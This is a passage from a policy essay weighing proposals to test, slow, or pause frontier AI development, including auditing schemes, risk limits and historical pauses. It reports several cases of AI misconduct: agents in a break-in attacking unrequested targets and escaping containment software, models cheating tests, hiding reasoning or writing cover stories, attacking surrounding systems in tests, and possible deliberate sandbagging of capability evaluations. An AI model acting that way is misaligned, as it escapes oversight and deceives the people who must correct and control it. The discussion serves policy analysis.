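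Amodei's June essay proposes a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester would be either a public agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's deployment. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add safeguards against political favoritism.

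The proposal is weakest on automated research, which happens inside the company, often before anyone outside can use the model. A power to block deployment would do little about that unless the law counted internal use as deployment. Amodei partly addresses this gap in his November essay, where he calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

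In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft did not require evaluators to have a license, although the June essay had proposed that the government authorize private evaluators. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

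Under the leaked draft's court test, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous and that the danger was close. In aviation, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which must show that a new aircraft design is safe before it can carry passengers. A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can block any model could use the power to punish a company that had offended the government, whereas a court would demand evidence.

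But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet with the evidence now available. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not determine whether some of them had crossed its biological thresholds. Government lawyers would start with less information and face the company's experts in court. When the evidence was unclear, the model would stay in use, and those are the cases where an independent power to stop it would matter most. A court could instead ask whether the developer had shown that its safeguards were adequate. That would keep the judge as a check on officials and leave the burden of proof with the company.

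Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

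By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also supports Amodei's position that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Lawsuits can make a developer more careful, but they usually come after the damage, so someone has to be able to act earlier when a model might cause a catastrophe.

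## The case for slowing development and deployment

The power to stop a model helps only once someone suspects a problem with it. People who favor a slowdown want more capable models to arrive more slowly, so that researchers have longer to find and fix faults. They argue that AI capabilities are improving faster than safety work, that today's models are well suited to safety research, and that slower development would preserve most of AI's benefits.

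### What the extra time would be for

In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He is also concerned about the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

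Researchers can measure how fast capabilities advance, as METR did for Anthropic. Safety research has no comparable measure, so the claim that it is falling behind rests largely on incidents and insiders' reports. Mills's sources said that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and that more capable models are better at cheating to pass. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their written reasoning or write a cover story, which weakens monitoring that relies on that reasoning. These accounts are anonymous, but Anthropic's head of alignment said publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

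Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong." He thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can examine their faults directly.

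A group of forecasters argue in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, that extra time is worth more later, because smarter AI systems can do more of the safety work. This is a reason to save some of the delay for later. The forecasters agree that aggressive slowing would be right at about the point where a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive slowing would clearly be good today, while others expect it to make little difference or help slightly.

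Lessons from current models may also not apply to more capable ones. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. If that is right, a year spent studying today's models would be less useful than Amodei hopes.

The length of task that agents can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If progress ran at half that speed, task length would still more than triple each year. The office firm would keep its current payment agent and wait longer for a better one. Waiting does have a downside, and Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

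### Asking for the means to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Their only request was that the US government "support an international effort" to develop those tools.

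The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down or pause now. News reports sometimes missed this. Deseret News (2026), for instance, reported that the signatories wanted companies to slow development until humans could be sure of controlling the models. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks so many people were able to sign because the letter separated preparing to slow down from actually doing so.

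A coordinated slowdown would need tools that let rivals check on one another. In June, two senior figures at Anthropic described a slowdown in which AI companies could verify that competitors abroad had stopped or slowed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they wanted to prevent anyone from using the agreement "to jump ahead in secret."

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total reached 1,224 by the next day and 1,376 by August 12. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most staff did not sign, but the share who did was much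 higher among the best-known researchers.

The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that survival required companies and countries to coordinate on slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

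Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, considered the letter too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier models think a slowdown may become necessary, but it is little evidence of how many of them wanted one in July.

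### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei went further in September and asked the industry to slow down now. Under his plan, companies would first accept embedded evaluators, who could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that slowing down does not mean halting training or technical progress.

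In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first two also count against a slowdown, though with less force, since a rival at full speed gains on a company that slows as well as on one that stops. Amodei's position therefore depends on how much of a lead there is to give up.

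Amodei proposes a law that would let governments stop particular models. Parekh (2026) summarizes its five parts in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and a government body or licensed tester could block training as well as release. Companies would also have to host embedded evaluators. The law would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security, which amounts to pausing individual models until they meet that condition.

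The remaining provision would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

Suppose a company finishes a significantly better model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 106 of those days, or 88% of the time. A 90-day wait would cut that to 30 days, or 25%. If the company finished a model every 60 days, a 90-day wait would always keep its researchers at least one model behind, while a 14-day wait would still let them use the newest one about three-quarters of the time. Anthropic's trial is therefore mainly a test of the procedure. The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait, and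 that he thinks even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

Anthropic has made larger changes to its staffing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei says the delay to its next model helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That figure shows staff used the time, but it is little evidence of progress on alignment, which was the main reason he gave for wanting more time.

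### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project worked out in more detail how the US government could enforce a slower pace. It proposes four instruments, which the government could introduce roughly in order, choosing between the second and the third. All four rely on auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

The simplest option for slowing development is a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors would measure the share of compute that customers used. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough instead. A company could get around the halt by building up training data to use once it ended, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways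 to run existing models. The AI Futures Project regards the halt as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

The second instrument requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable, but it would still earn money from the 70,000 that serve customers.

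Auditors would check where the compute went, but a company could still use customer work for research. For example, a friendly customer could use the model to generate training data and then sell the data to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves safety and capability together. The proposed answer is to publish the research, so that a company that used its safety chips to make models more capable would do all the work and hand the results to its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing the company's real systems, for fear of giving away its secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5% and letting auditors approve redactions case by case. Even with publication, it assumes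 that spending 25% on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability, so the company in the example would have the equivalent of 10,000 chips working on capability.

This rule would be adaptive because regulators would also track capability itself and change the shares if progress was too fast. Companies could respond by training models to do badly on capability tests. Auditors could look for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Another weakness is that, under a fixed share, a company that doubles its total compute can also double the compute it uses for capability.

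The third instrument is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Companies would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Auditors would check the model's age and judge whether each use counted as AI research. That judgment is the weak point, because a company could describe capability research as testing or safety work if the rule exempted those. The AI Futures Project would like such exemptions, but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse. The rule would slow a company most if each new model greatly sped up research, so people who doubt that this will happen can support the rule while expecting it to slow companies less. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

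The last instrument is a limit on risk. Several outside groups would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a cap. This would reward precautions that the other rules don't. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the best response would be to withdraw the model until the company had a fix, but that would earn it no credit under a compute quota.

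A risk limit is also the easiest of the four to corrupt. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. Outsiders can count chips, but they would struggle to prove that an estimate of 2% should have been 1%.

### From a total risk to a monthly limit

The AI Futures Project illustrates how the risk limit might work with the period between full automation of coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. In its example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI takes control irreversibly. With a risk limit, the US might reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about these figures and offers them only as an illustration. Assuming three frontier companies, it concludes that each could run a risk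 of roughly 1% a month.

The figure follows if each company adds the same independent risk, *r*, every month. Three companies over 18 months make 3 × 18 = 54 company-months, and the world has to get through all of them:

(1 − *r*)<sup>54</sup> = 1 − 0.40

*r* = 1 − 0.60<sup>1/54</sup> ≈ 0.0094

That is 0.94%, or about 1%. The same formula gives the monthly risk under other assumptions.

| Case | Total risk | Company-months | Risk per company per month |
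|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed for 18 months | 75% | 54 | 2.5% |
| Risk limit, still 18 months | 40% | 54 | 0.9% |
| Risk limit, 30 months | 40% | 90 | 0.6% |

The last row matters because 18 months is the length of the period at full speed, and a rule meant to slow companies down would probably lengthen it. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could gain about a year by acting alone. That would extend the period to 30 months, over which a limit of 1% would allow a total risk of 60%, above the 40% target. The monthly limit therefore has to fall as the slowdown lengthens, or the risk from the extra months will offset part of the delay's safety benefit.

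Even 1% a month is an extraordinary risk to permit, as the authors acknowledge. It is about one in 73,000 per hour, for an event that could end in human extinction. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Nobody could confirm such an estimate from experience either. By the arithmetic used earlier for the office agent's payments, showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years for three companies. The limit would depend entirely on the assessors' judgment. METR's existing report on risks across the industry gives no numerical estimates.

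### Slowdowns that have happened

OpenAI provides the clearest example of a company slowing its own research. After the break-in in July, it suspended work on its research computers in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI described these steps on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra, the model it suspected of having critical hacking abilities, were still on hold. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to new, more isolated systems.

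Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has paused parts of its development over safety for the first time. Its own policy committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity, so the decision was partly the result of a trigger agreed in advance. Outside pressure may also have contributed. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

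OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed four days later that the model had reached the critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also reported a test, based on the break-in, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI credits it to several long-running lines of research, some of which began well before the pause. The two weeks gave OpenAI time to strengthen isolation and widen monitoring, but it is hard to tell how much the pause improved the model's behavior.

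Companies can also slow deployment while development continues. Claw Times reports that in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find software flaws on its own, and gave it to selected organizations to help them secure their software. The maker of the office firm's accounting software could then repair a flaw before criminals have a tool that can find it.

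Such a head start lasts only until someone else builds a similar model. Anthropic itself released a safer version in June, which its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Within weeks, US officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's newer models, and Nolan reports that they forced OpenAI to delay the model's full release.

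Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Anthropic's shares still rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay without frightening its shareholders.

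### Strong models for internal use only

A company that halts public releases must still decide what to do with its model. Mills reports that some people in the industry would keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and sell products built on them, in fields such as science, mathematics and business software. Internal models can produce public benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

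Others inside the companies reject this answer. Some say researchers have no technical way to control the most advanced models and companies should stop training new ones. Several employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic holds that its responsibility begins in training and covers models it uses internally as well as those it releases. The break-in at Hugging Face supports that view because it happened during an internal test.

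Keeping a model internal also does not slow research. It could even speed research up, because chips that would have served customers become available for building the next model. If the danger comes mainly from AI that improves AI, internal research is the wrong use to leave unrestricted. The AI Futures Project's rules would restrict internal use instead. At least 70% of a company's compute would have to serve customers, and under the nine-month rule, the office firm could be using a new model to pay its suppliers while the developer's own researchers were still waiting to use it.

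## The case for pausing until safety is shown

Supporters of a pause want developers to stop building stronger models until somebody can show that the next ones are safe. A slowdown would still let developers build those models, only later.

The argument for pausing starts with mistakes that nobody can undo. Adaptive governance depends on people surviving each mistake and then correcting the rules. The office firm, for example, can lose money to a few forgers, lower its agent's payment limit and stay in business. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its drafters believe such a system would threaten everyone, whoever built it. If people lost control of it, they might never get to correct the rule that had allowed it.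 Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for that to happen, so the drafters would rather set the limits too low than too high.

Supporters also argue that nobody, including the companies that want to build much stronger AI systems, can yet show that those systems would be safe. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, quotes Amodei as saying in January that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control." He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover," an impression rather than a measurement, and was not sure there would be another warning in time.

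Supporters of a pause argue that developers should have to prove a system is safe before they build it, rather than others having to prove it is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) says that powerful AI should be developed only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence should be stronger the more a system could do. By that standard, a model that could automate AI research would need far more evidence of safety than a better spelling checker.

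Whether the case for a pause convinces someone depends mostly on whether they expect AI to be controllable. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing, quotes David Manheim, a participant who thought afterwards that the two sides differed far more in their predictions than in their values. People who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause, while most of those who expected the opposite were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

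### What each proposal would stop

In the 2023 letter, 27,565 signatories (as of early May that year) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The pause applied only to training, so existing models would have stayed in use. The signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

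No major lab announced a pause, and few people were willing to argue for a six-month one. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organizers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* covers less technology but has no time limit. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Under this prohibition, the office firm could keep upgrading its payment agents as long as they fell short of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a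 nonprofit, reported that Dean Ball and others criticized the statement for giving no details of how a moratorium would work. Its defenders replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, telling them to pause AI development. He did not say how long the pause should last or what conditions would allow development to resume. His main argument was that the companies had already promised to stop. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta had each said they would halt development if a model reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, which the company had dropped six months before his letter.

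Sanders then turned the demand into a bill with Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, and people who violate or evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but as of September it was unlikely to pass Congress.

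The permanent ban may reach further than its name suggests, because it covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the legislation, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could decide that the ban already applies to models on sale, in which case the temporary pause would have little additional effect.

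Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face make a narrower claim in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls, from only processing text to writing and running new code. They would rule out the top level but accept semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. Developers can block dangerous functions if they have written every function an agent can use, but not if the agent writes its own.

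Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping a person in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic, which is a weaker conclusion than that no one should build fully autonomous agents.

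The office agent chooses its own steps but uses only the tools the firm gave it, so it falls in the fourth level and could stay in use. Yet the same paper warns that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Coding agents are harder to place. An agent that writes and runs a small program in a sealed test environment fits the description of the top level, but elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems whose code goes beyond predefined constraints. The first reading would rule out most coding agents now in use, while the second would rule out very few.

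### Pausing now or at human level

Many people who favor a pause would wait for the right moment. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" pause that begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the leader's lead over its rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could spend nearly two years on safety. Waiting would also give researchers the most advanced models possible to study. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is, so supporters recommend cautious guesses about both.

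Katja Grace argues for pausing as soon as possible because agreement and enforcement take time, and models will keep improving in the meantime. By the time everyone is confident that models are dangerous, it will be late to begin. Grace also expects a first pause to make a second one easier, because governments would have set up the systems needed and people would have seen them work. This is less certain, since governments learned a lot from imposing Covid-19 lockdowns but also created opposition to imposing them again. A pause that seemed pointless could similarly reduce support for a later one.

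*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Michael Dickens, 2026) argues that waiting makes a pause harder to achieve. AI that could do most jobs as well as skilled people would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard against a pause. If it could speed up safety research, it could also speed up capability research, probably by more, because progress in capability is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do the work of a research team, inspectors would have trouble finding violators. Dickens accepts an important counterargument, that job losses to AI might make the public angry enough to force a pause.

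The two camps are closer than they were in 2023. AI now does a growing share of AI companies' research, so anyone who was waiting for models that could help with safety work already has some of that help. Next year's models will probably help more, but the same will be true a year from now, so the prospect of better models is not a reason to pick one stopping date over another. Dickens also concedes that even a pause "as soon as possible" may not begin until AI reaches human level, because governments need time to agree on it. Both camps therefore have reason to want preparations for a pause done early.

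### Knowing when to stop pausing

Opponents of a pause often ask how anyone would know that it was safe to end one. Supporters reply that if a company can't say what evidence would justify ending a pause, it also can't say what evidence justifies training its next model.

The reply is right that a test is needed, but until there is one, building stronger models produces evidence that a pause can't. Nobody could have discovered from GPT-4 that a thousand agents might organize an attack together. During a pause, researchers have time to study the models they have, but they can't observe how later ones will behave.

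Still, getting through another generation of models without a catastrophe proves less than it seems to. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new generation is harmless and that each carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. After three generations without one, the probability that they are dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>) / (0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.5) ≈ 0.42

The estimate has fallen only from 50% to 42%, and getting that evidence meant accepting a 14% chance of catastrophe. People can learn much more from smaller failures, at much lower risk, if those failures come first and people recognize them.

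Continuing for too long may also be impossible to undo. People who pause for too long lose benefits, including lives that better medicine would have saved, but they can still resume. However, a company that continues has to decide again with every new model, while a pause can last for years without anyone deciding anything. An official who ends a pause will get the blame for any disaster that follows. If nobody writes down the condition for ending a pause beforehand, it may go on after the reasons for it have gone.

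### Conditions for restarting

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares possible conditions for relaxing a treaty that caps the compute used to train a model. Past treaties offer little guidance, because Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found none with a specific test for when the agreement should end. Most instead cover what happens when a country wants to leave. The table gives Finke's grades for four of the conditions.

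| Condition for relaxing the limit | Captures the real risk | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set date arrives | Low | High | Developers can prepare to speed up as soon as it passes |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Calm under the limit does not show what would happen without it |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | It needs extraordinary cooperation |
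| Safety research and society's defenses improve enough | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how much is enough |

It is hard to decide which condition for ending a pause best captures the risk. One option is scientific consensus, as in the 2025 statement. Countries could appoint a council of experts to decide, but a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. A practical test would be clearer, though it can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A pause that ended because of the first result would have ended too soon.

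Finke therefore recommends deciding the conditions later. The treaty would run for five years while a new organization worked out what counts as adequate preparation for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data center. If the countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. But a government eager to resume could refuse to extend, and the limit would lapse without anyone having shown that AI was safe. Better data and algorithms would also keep improving models under the cap.

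Sanders's bills tie the end of a pause to procedural steps. Under the September bill, advanced development could restart once the agency had rules and reviews in place, and the rules would determine how much safety was required. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the text, under which the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates" it. Anyone could verify that such a law had passed, but its passage would show only that Congress was satisfied.

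### Public opinion

The polling center AP-NORC found in October 2026 that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI development was moving too fast, while 8% thought it was too slow. According to the Center for AI Safety, a poll released with the 2025 statement found that about two-thirds of US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until someone had proved it safe and controllable.

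These results support restraint in general more than they support any particular pause. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a slowdown rather than a pause, and people can easily favor requiring proof of safety when the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of waiting. Finke also notes that data are sparse outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain, so the polls provide little evidence of how people elsewhere would react to an international pause.

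### Four earlier pauses

Societies have often held technologies back. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A bacteria. US regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that restraint can last for decades and can also do serious harm.

| Pause | Scope | Length | Restart condition | Result |
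|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About seven months | Scientists assess the hazards or find ways to contain them | Most work resumed under safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New US federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | About three years | The government adopts a policy for judging such work | Funding resumed, with case-by-case review |
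| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | All flights of the aircraft | 20 months in the US | Regulators approve new software and pilot training | The aircraft returned to service |
| Waymo, 2026 | Driverless freeway trips | Began in November 2026 | In California, the state lifts its bar | City trips continued |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone experiments such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched containment to the estimated danger, much like risk tiers for agents. The accidents they feared did not happen, and the government later relaxed its rules. But the field was small, relied heavily on public grants and had little to sell.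 Biologists could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI companies, by contrast, have billions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI's agents have already got around the software meant to contain them.

In October 2014 the US government paused gain-of-function research by stopping new funding for experiments that might make certain viruses deadlier or easier to catch, and it asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause first affected 21 projects, and officials granted exceptions to 10 of them before it ended. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training, so withholding grants would not stop them. The length of the pause is also relevant to Sanders and Casar's bill, which has a similar restart condition, because the government took three years to agree on a policy for a couple of dozen projects. In May 2025 it again suspended funding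 for dangerous research of this kind.

Regulators knew what had to change in the 737 MAX, which had crashed twice and killed 346 people. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make the aircraft's software push the nose down. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, and pilots had to train on it. Inspectors could test that repair. A frontier model usually has no single part that engineers can replace to stop it from deceiving people, and a fix that works in one test may fail in another. Airlines could also fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, whereas a general pause would cover every frontier model.

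The grounding also supports the argument about the burden of proof. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Waymo's cars are the most like AI agents of the four, because they choose their own actions. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. It kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to Carscoops, by the end of the month Waymo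 had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. That average is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway, so a narrow pause was still reasonable. But the pause may cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers. The office firm could likewise suspend only its agent's payments to new suppliers.

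The comparison is much weaker for frontier models. Waymo can measure its cars against human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, and each crash harms only a few people. Nobody has a record like that for an AI system that could automate AI research.

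## The case against a general slowdown or pause

Opponents of a general slowdown or pause think that people learn how AI fails mostly by using it, just as Waymo has a safety record because its cars have been carrying passengers. They also argue that society can protect itself without holding the technology back, that the companies asking for a slowdown would profit from one, and that slowing every use alike is poorly targeted.

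### Learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis. Epic's own tests suggested that the tool was accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but couldn't help predict sepsis before doctors had spotted it themselves. More tests on the same data would have kept giving the same reassuring result.

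Slower deployment also delays evidence about rare failures. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 failure requires 30,000 payments. A thousand offices could together make that many in under two weeks, while ten would need more than two years.

But if the agent did empty the account once in 10,000 payments, the offices would lose three accounts, on average, while gathering that evidence. A trial in a few hospitals would probably have exposed the sepsis tool's fault just as well as a wide release did. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 analysis of what happens after limits on training end, adds that developers can share a model with safety researchers without releasing it, although the public then has less chance to prepare for what is coming.

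Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and that how fast companies develop it matters much less. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, is evidence against this. Learning from use is a good reason not to halt deployment altogether, but a much weaker reason to object to a staged release or to limits on what companies do with models before releasing them.

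### Resilience instead of restriction
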